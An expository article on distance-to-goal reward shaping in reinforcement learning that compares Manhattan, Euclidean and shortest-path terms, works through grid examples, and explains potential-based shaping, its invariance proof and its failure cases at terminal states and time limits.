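# Distance-to-goal reward shaping in reinforcement learning: when Manhattan and Euclidean terms help and when they mislead

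## What does a distance-to-goal term add to a reward?

Reward shaping adds extra reward to a reinforcement-learning task to guide learning. In navigation tasks, the extra reward usually depends on the agent's distance from the goal. The agent receives more reward when it is near the goal, or receives some for each step that brings it closer. A distance term can greatly shorten training, and computing a straight-line distance requires only the coordinates of the agent and the goal. However, the term can also leave an agent stuck against a wall or walking back and forth to collect small rewards. The outcome depends on how the designer measures distance and converts it into reward.

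### States, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in a state s (in a maze, its position) and chooses an action a. The environment responds with a new state s' and a number r, the reward. The reward that defines the task, before any shaping, is the task reward. The agent tries to obtain a large return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

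G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting therefore favors reaching the reward sooner. If γ were 1 and the only reward lay at the goal, a route of 300 steps would earn the same return as the shortest one.

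Most navigation tasks consist of episodes. Each begins at a start position and ends when the agent enters a terminal state, such as the goal or a cell of lava, or reaches a time limit, measured in steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents on small grid mazes with a limit of 324 steps. Nothing follows a terminal state, so its future return is zero, whereas an agent that runs out of time is in an ordinary state from which it could have continued.

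A policy specifies the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, and there may be several optimal policies. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that knew all the Q-values could act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

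Q-learning is a method for estimating these numbers from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects the entry that it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a' available in the new state, and it is zero if that state is terminal. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much a single experience changes the estimate. During learning, the agent mostly takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally a random one, so that it also tries actions that look poor. Policy-gradient methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, adjust the policy directly, making actions more probable when they turn out better than expected.

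### Why a sparse reward is slow to learn from

In a simple example, an agent moves on a 7×7 grid with cells written as (column, row). It starts at (1,1), and the goal is (7,7). It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall or off the edge leaves it where it is. The task reward is 1 for the move that enters the goal and 0 for every other move. This reward is sparse, meaning that it has the same value, here 0, at every step except the one that reaches the goal.

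The shortest route takes 12 moves, and 924 routes have that length. With γ = 0.99, each has a return of 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.895, because the reward comes on the twelfth move and discounting starts on the second. An agent that bumps into the edge on its first move can still get 0.99¹² ≈ 0.886. So the Q-values of a good first move and a useless one differ by less than 0.01, and the agent has to reach the goal to learn even this difference.

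At first the agent reaches the goal only by luck. Moving at random, it needs about 250 moves on average to get from one corner of this grid to the opposite corner, some twenty times the length of the shortest route. On a 20 × 20 grid, it needs about 3,100 moves, while the shortest route takes 38. If the time limit is 100 steps, most early episodes on the small grid end without any reward.

The agent then learns very little from its first success. If α = 0.1 and every entry in the table begins at zero, each update before the last move of the episode is 0.1 × (0 + 0 − 0) = 0. Only the entry for the final move, say from (6,7) into the goal, changes, and it becomes 0.1. The next time the agent takes this route, the entry for the move into (6,7) becomes 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.0099. Nonzero values therefore spread back one cell per successful episode. Even an agent that repeated the same 12 moves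 each time would have to succeed 12 times before the entry for its first move rose above zero, and that entry would then be about 10⁻¹². Algorithms that pass reward back over several steps at once reduce this second problem, but the agent still has to find the goal before there is any reward to pass back.

A distance term supplies a signal before the agent has ever seen the goal.

### Three distances

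Let the agent be at column x and row y. The Manhattan distance to the goal is the horizontal offset plus the vertical offset:

m = |7 − x| + |7 − y|

The name comes from the street plan of Manhattan, where a taxi has to drive along the blocks. The Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line:

e = √((7 − x)² + (7 − y)²)

The shortest-path distance b is the fewest moves to the goal around walls and hazards. Researchers also call it the geodesic distance, or the BFS distance because it is usually computed with breadth-first search. The search labels the goal 0, its free neighbours 1, their unlabelled free neighbours 2, and so on until every reachable cell has a number. This requires a map. Without one, the agent may be able to learn an estimate. *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, uses a learned "minimum action distance"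 in its shaping term.

From the start of the open grid, m = 6 + 6 = 12 and e = √72 ≈ 8.5. The shortest path is also 12 moves, since no walls force a detour. Manhattan distance equals shortest-path distance in any open grid where the agent moves in four directions, and Euclidean distance is never larger. Each useful move lowers the Manhattan distance by exactly 1 but lowers the Euclidean distance by varying amounts. The first step from (1,1) to (2,1) lowers the Euclidean distance by 0.68, while an equally useful step from (1,6) to (1,7) lowers it by only 0.08.

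Adding a wall along column 4 with a single gap at row 1 leaves the start 12 moves from the goal, because the agent can still walk along the bottom row through the gap and then climb. Only 28 of the 924 shortest routes remain, however. From other cells, the path becomes much longer. At (3,7), the agent is in the same row as the goal and four columns away, so the Manhattan and Euclidean distances are both 4. To reach the goal, it has to go down 6 cells, across 4 and up 6, which takes 16 moves.

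| Cell | Manhattan | Euclidean | Shortest path, open grid | Shortest path, walled grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), the start | 12 | 8.5 | 12 | 12 |
| (3,1), beside the gap | 10 | 7.2 | 10 | 10 |
| (3,4) | 7 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| (3,7), behind the wall | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| (5,7), past the wall | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Left of the wall, the Manhattan distance is 14 − x − y and the shortest-path distance is 12 + y − x, so the Manhattan distance is too low by 2(y − 1). Each move up lowers the Manhattan distance by one and raises the shortest-path distance by one. By Manhattan distance, (3,7) is two thirds of the way from the start to the goal, yet the agent has further to go from there than it did from the start.

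Designers still often choose a distance that leaves out obstacles. In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) shaped rewards in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid tasks, using the fewest moves to the goal if nothing were in the way. A distance term's name also may not match its formula. In *Adaptive Path-Planning for Autonomous Robots* (2025), a reward listed under "Manhattan distance" is minus the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets. At the start of the 7 × 7 grid, that reward would be −6, whereas minus the Manhattan distance would be −12.

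### Three ways of paying for distance

After choosing a distance d, the designer still has to decide what the shaping term F rewards. The agent learns from r + F, where r is the task reward. The examples below use the Manhattan distance in the open grid as d and set γ to 0.99.

A per-step distance reward depends on the agent's position after each step. The simplest version is a penalty, F = −d(s'). A step from (1,1) to (2,1) reduces the distance from 12 to 11 and adds −11 to the reward. Other versions add a positive amount that grows as the agent approaches the goal. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026), a paper on tree-search planning, includes two such rewards on maps with holes. One depends on the inverse cube of a Manhattan distance that ignores the holes, and it is tiny except near the goal. The other increases as the shortest-path distance around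 the holes decreases.

A progress bonus is based on the change in distance to the goal. Its one-sided form is F = max(0, d(s) − d(s')), which gives 1 for the step from (1,1) to (2,1) and 0 for the step back. The two-sided form omits the maximum, so the step back gives −1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used a one-sided bonus based on Euclidean distance as a control in their experiments.

Potential-based shaping starts from a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that expresses how promising the state is, and pays a discounted difference:

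F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed this form and proved that it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. With a distance, the natural potential is Φ = −d, so closer cells have higher potential. For the step from (1,1) to (2,1), the formula gives 0.99 × (−11) + 12 = 1.11. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) uses the negative Manhattan distance as the potential to speed up the training of a simulated human in a gridworld with a sparse goal reward.

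| Step | Per-step penalty | One-sided bonus | Two-sided bonus | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) to (2,1), closer | −11 | +1 | +1 | +1.11 |
| (2,1) to (1,1), further away | −12 | 0 | −1 | −0.88 |
| Bump into the edge at (1,1) | −12 | 0 | 0 | +0.12 |

The potential-based column is similar to the two-sided bonus but not equal to it, because γ multiplies only the new potential. This is also why an agent that stays where it is receives a small positive reward. The per-step penalty is a different kind of term because it accumulates for as long as the episode lasts. Along a shortest route, the penalties add up to −66 before discounting, while the progress bonuses add up to 12, the distance covered.

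All these numbers are large compared with a goal reward of 1, so designers normally scale them down. Khabibullaev and Dandekar divide the distance by its value at the start, which makes the potential there −1. On the open grid the divisor is 12, and the first step towards the goal earns about 0.09. In Q-learning with α = 0.1, the entry for that step becomes 0.009 the first time the agent takes it, and the entry for a bump becomes 0.001. After trying each move once, the agent already prefers the moves towards the goal, whereas the sparse reward would have left all four entries at zero.

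### What is optimal, and what happens during learning

Adding F gives the agent a new return to maximise. The best policy under that return depends only on the reward and the grid, so one can work it out on paper without training an agent. An agent's path towards that policy during training also depends on the algorithm, the starting values in the table, the amount of random exploration, and the time limit.

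To get out of (3,7), the cell behind the wall, an agent must first move down or left. Under potential-based shaping with the unscaled Manhattan distance, moving down to (3,6) earns 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95, while pushing against the wall earns +0.04. With the shortest-path distance, the same move down earns +1.15 and the push +0.16. The optimal policies are the same in both cases, but on its first visits to the cell, a Q-learning agent gets more shaping reward for pushing against the wall under the Manhattan distance and for moving down under the shortest-path distance.

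An online textbook chapter, *Reward shaping*, tests an extreme case by reversing the sign of a distance potential, so that every step away from the goal counts as progress. On a 4 × 3 grid, the Q-learning agent still learned a nearly optimal policy, but its episodes were far longer than those of an unshaped agent on a bigger grid. On a larger map, the run with the reversed potential never finished.

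Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that an unchanged optimal policy does not mean the agent will stay out of dangerous states while it is still learning. An agent may walk into lava thousands of times before it learns a policy that always avoids it. These accidents matter little in a simulator but a good deal on a physical robot.

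## Which distance rewards change the behaviour that is optimal?

Shaping changes the optimal behaviour when some other behaviour gains more in shaping reward than it loses in task reward. This can happen with per-step distance rewards and one-sided progress bonuses, because the agent can keep collecting them without making net progress towards the goal. Whether this is optimal depends on the weight c that the designer gives the shaping term. For the open 7 × 7 grid with a task reward of 1 at the goal, one can calculate the weight at which the optimal behaviour changes.

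### Waiting next to the goal

A closeness reward pays more the nearer the agent is. Let it be F = c(1 − d(s')/12), where d is the Manhattan distance, so that F grows from 0 at the start to c at the goal. An agent at (6,7), one cell from the goal, can finish and receive 1 + c. It can also push against the outer wall, stay at distance 1 and receive 11c/12. If it pushes forever, with γ = 0.99, its return is

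(11c/12)(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = (11c/12)/0.01 ≈ 91.7c

Waiting is worth more than finishing, which is worth 1 + c, once c exceeds about 0.011. With c = 0.1, which looks small next to a goal reward of 1, waiting is worth 9.2 and finishing 1.1.

The threshold is low because delay reduces the return only slightly when γ is close to 1. One extra push earns 0.917c, and finishing a step later loses 1% of 1 + c. With γ = 0.9, the loss is 10% and the threshold rises to 0.12. With γ = 0.999, the threshold falls to 0.0011, and without discounting, any positive c makes delay worthwhile. A time limit does not change the threshold. Above the threshold, an agent that can see how many steps remain does best by pushing against the wall until one step is left and then entering the goal.

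A closeness reward can also rise much more steeply near the goal. Suppose the goal reward is 3 and a step ending m cells from the goal earns 0.1/m³. The agent then gets 0.00006 per step at a distance of 12 cells, 0.0125 at two cells and 0.1 at one. Assume the agent has a fixed number of steps and does not discount rewards. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent earns as much by waiting beside the goal for 30 steps as by entering it, so the best plan is to wait there and enter on the last step. If the agent can instead remain at the goal and receive 3 on every further step, it has no reason to wait.

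### Ending the episode early

Subtracting c from the closeness reward turns it into a penalty, −cd/12. The two terms rank the cells identically and differ by c at every step. In a task that never ends, this constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it doesn't change which policy is optimal. In an episodic task, the agent's behaviour determines how many times it receives the constant, so a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

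A penalty is harmless on the open grid if the goal is the only terminal state. With F = −cd(s'), where d is the Manhattan distance, an agent that starts 12 moves away can be no closer than 12 − k after k moves. A shortest route achieves this at every step, so no other route has a smaller total penalty, however large c is. With the Euclidean distance, the agent still takes a shortest route, but only 64 of the 924 shortest routes remain optimal. These routes zigzag along the diagonal, because among cells the same number of moves from the goal, those nearest the diagonal have the smallest straight-line distance.

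A second terminal state changes the result. Suppose (2,1), next to the start, is a pit that ends the episode with a task reward of 0, and the step into it carries no distance penalty. The agent can still reach the goal in 12 moves by going up first, with a total distance penalty of 66c, the same as on any shortest route. Without discounting, the return is 1 − 66c for reaching the goal this way and 0 for entering the pit, so entering the pit is optimal once c exceeds 1/66, or about 0.015. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.014. If the step into the pit is also penalised for the pit's distance of 11, the undiscounted threshold rises to 1/55.

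Dividing by the same 12 makes this comparable with the closeness reward. The pit then becomes optimal at a weight of about 0.17, some fifteen times the weight at which waiting beats finishing. On this grid, a penalty can therefore have a larger weight than a closeness reward before it changes the optimal behaviour. That limit falls quickly as maps grow, so a weight that works on a small map can make giving up optimal on a larger one. A walk from distance D incurs a total penalty of cD(D − 1)/2. The total is 15c from six cells away but 703c from one corner of a 20 × 20 grid to the other, which lowers the limit to 0.0014.

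Penalising the agent for falling into the pit helps. A penalty of 1 doubles the undiscounted threshold on the 7 × 7 grid to 1/33. The designer has to choose the pit penalty with the distance penalty in mind, since the distance penalty can also make a short route past lava worth the risk.

### A distance penalty that failed without any pit

A distance reward may also fail for reasons that these calculations leave out. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, tried several on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to push a box to a target on a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, or pick up a box and hold it at a target that was usually in the air. The shaped rewards had the form

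r = λ|g − x|ᵖ − |g − x'|ᵖ

where g is the target, x and x' are the positions of the object before and after the step, and λ and p are settings that the researchers varied. With λ = 0 this is a per-step penalty on distance, and with λ = 1 it is a two-sided progress bonus. These terms replaced the task reward, which was −1 on every step with the object outside the target area and 0 otherwise.

The arm learned none of the three tasks with any of these rewards. The researchers used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous movements, both alone and with hindsight experience replay. Hindsight replay stores each attempt a second time as if the place where the object ended up had been the target, so a failed attempt also provides an example of success. With the original reward, DDPG alone also failed, but the combination solved all three tasks almost perfectly. Even the best shaped reward, the squared penalty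 −|g − x'|², failed. Rescaling the distances, clipping large ones and adding a term that drew the gripper towards the object did not make the training succeed.

Andrychowicz and colleagues gave two reasons. First, the shaped reward differs greatly from the test of success, which for the box was whether it ended within 7 cm of the target. If the box starts 30 cm away, moving it to 10 cm removes 89% of the squared-distance penalty, while the next 3 cm, which decide whether the attempt succeeds, remove less than 6%. Second, the penalty discourages exploration. A clumsy push often sends the box the wrong way, so an arm that cannot yet control the box may do best by leaving it alone, and in some runs the arm did learn not to touch it. This is a local optimum: small changes to the behaviour increase the penalty, but bringing the box to the target and keeping it there would have reduced it. The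 second reason therefore concerns learning, not which behaviour is optimal.

The same paper includes a toy task in which a squared distance does work. The agent has to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. The squared distance between the strings is the number of bits that differ, which is also the fewest flips needed, so every useful action lowers it by 1. Manhattan distance has the same property on an open grid. The distance from a box to its target lacks this property because the gripper must reach the box before that distance can change. The experiments date from 2017 and cover one algorithm, so they are poor evidence of how newer methods would perform.

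### Walking back and forth

A one-sided progress bonus with weight c pays nothing for standing still, but the agent can step back free of charge and sell the same cell of progress again and again. With γ = 0.99, stepping forward and back forever is worth

c(1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = c/0.0199 ≈ 50c

The shaped return is highest if the agent first walks to (6,7), collecting 11 bonuses, and then oscillates. From (6,7) it has to start with a step back, so oscillating is worth 49.7c, compared with 1 + c for finishing. Oscillating is therefore optimal once c exceeds about 0.021. A two-sided bonus removes this gain because it subtracts as much for the step back as it adds for the step forward.

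In the standard example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 m away. A Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), describes the balancing task. The agent sensed the lean of the bicycle and the angle of the handlebars, and could turn the handlebars or shift its weight. Its only signal was a penalty for falling over, and it fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. In the usual account of the ride to the goal, the agent at first received a reward for moving towards the goal and no penalty for moving away, and it rode in circles.

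If the goal is far away, each lap of a circle brings the bicycle closer by about one diameter and then takes it the same distance back. The agent receives a bonus for the approach and no penalty for the retreat. It rides about 3.14 diameters per lap and is rewarded for one, so it earns roughly a third as much per metre as it would by riding straight. But the straight ride ends after a kilometre. Without discounting, an agent that can balance for long enough collects more bonus by circling than by riding to the goal once it has circled for about 3.1 km.

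In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives a different reason why a bicycle might circle. If the designer rewards balance at every step, these rewards can outweigh the one for arriving. When turning towards the goal risks a fall, the agent may then earn more by continuing to circle. This is the same error as rewarding an agent for waiting next to the goal. Parr's second example is a football robot that earns a reward for reaching the ball and ends up vibrating against it without ever trying to score.

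He concludes from these cases that, without discounting, the shaping reward around any closed loop should add up to zero. Pushing against a wall is a one-step loop, and the closeness reward gives up to 11c/12 for it. Stepping forward and back is a two-step loop, and the one-sided bonus gives c for it. The two-sided bonus totals zero around every loop on the grid.

### Per-step bonuses written by language models

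Repeated bonuses also appear in shaping code that language models write. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a task description and had it write a Python shaping function. They then trained agents with PPO on nine MiniGrid tasks and four continuous-control tasks, using ten random seeds in most conditions. MiniGrid training lasted 3,000 episodes.

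One of the generated functions, for DoorKey-8×8, gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach the goal, but it learned to walk in circles and completed the task in about 5% of episodes. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding and found it repeatedly in the generated code. The bonus does not depend on distance, but the calculation for the one-sided bonus also applies here. With their γ of 0.99, a loop in which every second action is a step forward has a discounted return of 50 × 0.02 = 1, the same as receiving a goal reward of 1 immediately. An agent that needs 20 moves to reach such a goal gets a discounted goal reward of only 0.83, plus a few bonuses on the way.

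The researchers also tested a version with feedback. After a trial run of 500 episodes, the model received the results and warnings about likely faults, and could revise its code up to three times. One warning appeared when the average shaped return was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, which suggested that the agent was collecting shaping rewards without finishing the task. The table gives the success rate over the last 100 training episodes.

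| Task | No shaping | Model's first attempt | After feedback | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped most in tasks with stages, such as picking up a key, that a function could reward once. In LavaGap and FourRooms, where the agent mainly has to find its way, unshaped agents had the highest average, although LavaGap results varied too much between seeds to distinguish them from agents trained with the hand-written reward. First attempts at generating a function also differed widely. On DoorKey-8×8, the success rate had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between generated functions and 0.3 points between training runs with the same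 function, so a designer who sees one function work learns little about whether the next will.

It is less clear whether the feedback itself produced the gains. When the model received only the numbers from the trial run, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding back a fixed list of common faults, without diagnosing the specific function, raised it to 87.6% and 70.7%. In a later comparison, three language models received the same list and a full description of the task's interface before their first attempt. None of the six differences between first attempts and revised code remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the model in advance to avoid repeated bonuses and other common mistakes.

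For the robot-arm tasks, the instructions were to base bonuses on reductions in distance. Success on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target, rose from 65.0% without the generated term to 77.0% with it. On FetchReach, which uses a seven-jointed arm, it rose only from 6.5% to 7.5%. Neither task involves an object, so the arm's movement changes the distance directly, which makes these tasks easier to shape than the pushing and lifting tasks of 2017.

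### How small a per-step reward has to be

Parr notes that careful scaling might prevent such failures but is tricky in practice. One can derive a safe size. Suppose F lies between 0 and B on every step. Over an episode it then adds between 0 and B/(1 − γ) to the return, whatever the agent does. Let δ be the smallest gap, in any state, between the Q-value of an optimal action and that of an action that is not optimal. Shaping cannot lower the Q-value of the optimal action, and it can raise that of the other action by at most B/(1 − γ). The worse action therefore cannot catch up if

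B < (1 − γ)δ

The same condition applies to penalties between −B and 0. If the term can be positive or negative, B is the largest bonus plus the largest penalty. Even when the condition holds, shaping may break ties between equally good actions, as the Euclidean penalty did when it left only 64 of 924 routes optimal.

On the open grid, the smallest gap is 0.99¹¹ − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.009, between a useful move and a push against the edge at the start. The condition then requires B to be below 0.00009. For the closeness reward, B equals c, and the actual threshold of 0.011 is over a hundred times higher. The general condition is strict because it must hold even for a term that rewards exactly the wrong moves, whereas the closeness reward mostly favours the right ones. A designer with a map can calculate the actual threshold, as above, and use a larger weight than the general condition allows.

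Without discounting, any positive closeness reward, however small, makes prompt arrival suboptimal, because waiting does not reduce the goal reward. The designer can still make reaching the goal better than never reaching it. If the shaping reward is at most B per step and the time limit is T steps, an agent that never arrives collects at most BT in shaping, so a goal reward of 1 is larger whenever B is below 1/T. For a limit of 100 steps, B must be below 0.01. The forward bonus of 0.02 in DoorKey would meet this condition only with a limit of fewer than 50 steps.

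## Why does a potential difference leave the optimal policy unchanged, and when does the guarantee fail?

Adding the shaping reward F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance. Ng and colleagues proved this for any potential Φ, even one that rises with distance from the goal, so potential-based shaping has no maximum safe weight, unlike per-step rewards. The proof relies on the factor γ and on the potential being zero when an episode ends, so an implementation that gets either wrong can lose the guarantee.

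### The proof

Suppose an agent moves from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. Its discounted shaping reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each intermediate state appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which makes this a telescoping sum. After T steps, the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and so does the first term, γᵀΦ(s_T), as long as the potential is bounded. The first term is also zero if the episode ends in a terminal state with a potential of zero. In both cases, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

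On the open 7 × 7 grid, let the potential be minus the Manhattan distance divided by 12, so it is −1 at the start. Shaping then raises the return from 0.895 to 1.895 for a shortest route, from 0.886 to 1.886 for an agent that first bumps into the edge, and from 0 to 1 for an agent that steps back and forth forever. The one-sided progress bonus could make stepping back and forth better than finishing, but here the shortest route stays ahead of it by 0.895 however large the potential is.

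Starting the same sum from any state s gives the shaped Q-values:

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The correction is the same for every action in a state, so the best action remains the best. At (3,7), behind the wall, the goal is 16 moves away. Moving down has a Q-value of 0.860, and pushing against the wall has a Q-value of 0.851. The unscaled Manhattan potential at (3,7) is −4, so the shaped Q-values are 4.860 and 4.851. Pushing against the wall earns more shaping reward at first, but moving down is still better because later shaping rewards on the route make up the difference.

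Ng and colleagues derived the identity from the Bellman equation, which relates a Q-value to the next reward and the best Q-value in the next state:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s', a')]

Here E is the expected value. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q − Φ in place of Q. With γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q − Φ must be the shaped Q-value. The identity also holds for the Q-values of any fixed policy. A policy whose return is 0.05 below the best in the shaped task is therefore also 0.05 below the best in the original task. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an unshaped agent makes the same updates if its initial Q-values include the potential.

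### What a loop earns

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that the steps of a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, but looping cannot raise the agent's total shaping return. This corrects a common explanation of the theorem, which is that a loop earns no shaping reward.

The common claim is true without discounting, which is the condition Parr recommended. With discounting, Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that a loop of L steps from s back to s earns (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive when Φ(s) is negative. For example, with the unscaled Manhattan potential, stepping from (1,1) to (2,1) and back earns 1.11 − 0.99 × 0.88 ≈ 0.24.

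The loop also delays all the shaping rewards that follow. At (1,1), these are worth 12 in total. After a two-step loop, they are worth only 0.99² × 12 ≈ 11.76, and the 0.24 earned on the loop exactly makes up the difference. The loop also delays the goal reward by two steps, and nothing makes up for that delay.

### Why no other form is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved that for any additive term that is not a potential difference, there is some task in which adding it makes a suboptimal policy optimal. A designer who knows nothing about the task's dynamics or reward can therefore rely only on potential differences to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

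A term that is not a potential difference can still leave the optimal policy unchanged in some tasks. The per-step penalty on Manhattan distance, for example, is harmless on the open grid unless there is also a pit. Grześ (2017) points out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that transition probabilities can also make a term safe. Suppose an agent on a slippery floor gets +1 for slipping left and −1 for slipping right. The term doesn't affect the optimal policy if both slips are equally likely whatever the agent does, but if one action makes slipping left more likely, the term favours that action.

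*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) considers a designer who knows which moves are impossible, such as walking through a wall, but not the task reward or the probabilities of the other moves. If different actions can lead to different next states, as they do on a grid, potential differences are still the only additive terms that are safe in every task that fits this knowledge. Using a different term safely requires more information, such as the gaps between Q-values that determine how small a per-step reward must be.

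Bahrpeyma describes another option, generalized reward matching, which gives the agent bonuses and then subtracts each one in full, adjusted for discounting, before the episode ends.

### Potentials at terminal states

In an episodic task, the agent's actions determine where the episode ends. If terminal states have different potentials, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) adds a reward that depends on which one the agent reaches. Grześ gives an example in which an agent in a state with potential 0 is one step away from two exits.

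| Exit | Task reward | Potential | Reward with shaping | Reward if terminal potentials are zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0 | 1000 | 1000γ | 0 |
| g₂ | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ | 100 |

The agent should choose g₂. With shaping, it prefers g₁ if 1000γ > 100 + 10γ, which means γ > 10/99, or about 0.10. With γ = 0.99, g₁ gives 990 and g₂ gives 109.9. Setting both terminal potentials to zero makes g₂ the better choice again.

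The problem arises because the program ends the episode at g₁. If the agent stayed there forever and kept receiving shaping rewards, it would get (γ − 1) × 1000 on every further step. Discounted to the time of arrival, these penalties would add up to −1000 and cancel the prize. Setting the terminal potential to zero removes the prize, so no later penalties are needed to cancel it.

Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the sum then ends with the potential of the last state before the exit, which also depends on the agent's actions.

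With Φ = −d, the potential is already zero at the goal, but the designer has to set it to zero at lava cells. Stepping into lava from state s then earns a positive shaping reward of d(s). This cannot make stepping into lava optimal, but it can lead to more deaths during training.

Giving every exit the same potential C leaves the optimal policy unchanged if there is no discounting and every episode ends at an exit. With discounting, the leftover term γᵀC depends on the episode's length T. A goal reward of 1 is then effectively worth 1 + γC, so if γ = 0.99 and C is below about −1.01, the optimal policy is to never reach the goal.

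A constant reward per step differs from potential-based shaping only at the end of an episode. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of k per step is equivalent to a constant potential of −k/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 corresponds to a potential of 1 everywhere. Potential-based shaping would subtract 1 from the reward on the last step, when the potential drops to zero. An ordinary step penalty subtracts only another 0.01, which favours ending the episode early.

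Some researchers keep non-zero terminal potentials on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that in a sparse task with zero terminal potentials, all episodes that end without reaching the goal have the same return, no matter how close to the goal the agent ended. The paper's method gives up guaranteed policy invariance in the hope of faster learning.

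### Potentials at a time limit

The right potential for the state where an episode times out depends on the purpose of the time limit, and researchers have made different choices. Grześ, like Müller and Kudenko, sets the potential to zero in the state where time runs out, even if that state has a non-zero potential in the middle of an episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the usual potential, because the last state is not terminal.

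*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two purposes of a time limit. The limit may be part of the task, as in a timed game. The return after the cut-off is then zero, and the agent should be able to see how much time remains. Or the limit may exist only to restart training from varied positions. The algorithm should then bootstrap, meaning that it includes an estimate of the return the agent would have received after the cut-off.

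Their grid example shows that the two purposes can lead to different behaviour. A goal in one corner is worth 50 and a goal in the opposite corner is worth 20. Each move costs 1, staying put is free, and the episode lasts three steps. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to walk to the closest goal when it had enough time and to stay put otherwise. An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit learned to walk to the more valuable goal.

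The potential at the cut-off has to match this choice. Let V(s) be the expected future return from s without shaping. With shaping, the value is V(s) − Φ(s), so an accurate bootstrap at the cut-off includes −γᵀΦ(s_T). This cancels the leftover term if the designer keeps the potential. Without bootstrapping, nothing cancels that term, so the designer has to set the potential to zero. The table gives the error in the shaped return, apart from the constant −Φ(s₀).

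| | No return after the cut-off | Bootstrap from the last state |
|---|---|---|
| Potential set to zero | 0 | −γᵀΦ(s_T) |
| Potential kept | γᵀΦ(s_T) | 0 |

On the open grid with the scaled Manhattan potential and a limit of 100 steps, γᵀ is 0.37. An agent still at the start when time runs out gets 0.37 too much if the designer sets the potential to zero and bootstraps, and 0.37 too little if the designer keeps the potential and does not bootstrap. The error shrinks as the limit grows. With Khabibullaev and Dandekar's limit of 324 steps, it is at most about 4% of the potential's largest absolute value, and the difference between two policies' returns changes by at most twice that.

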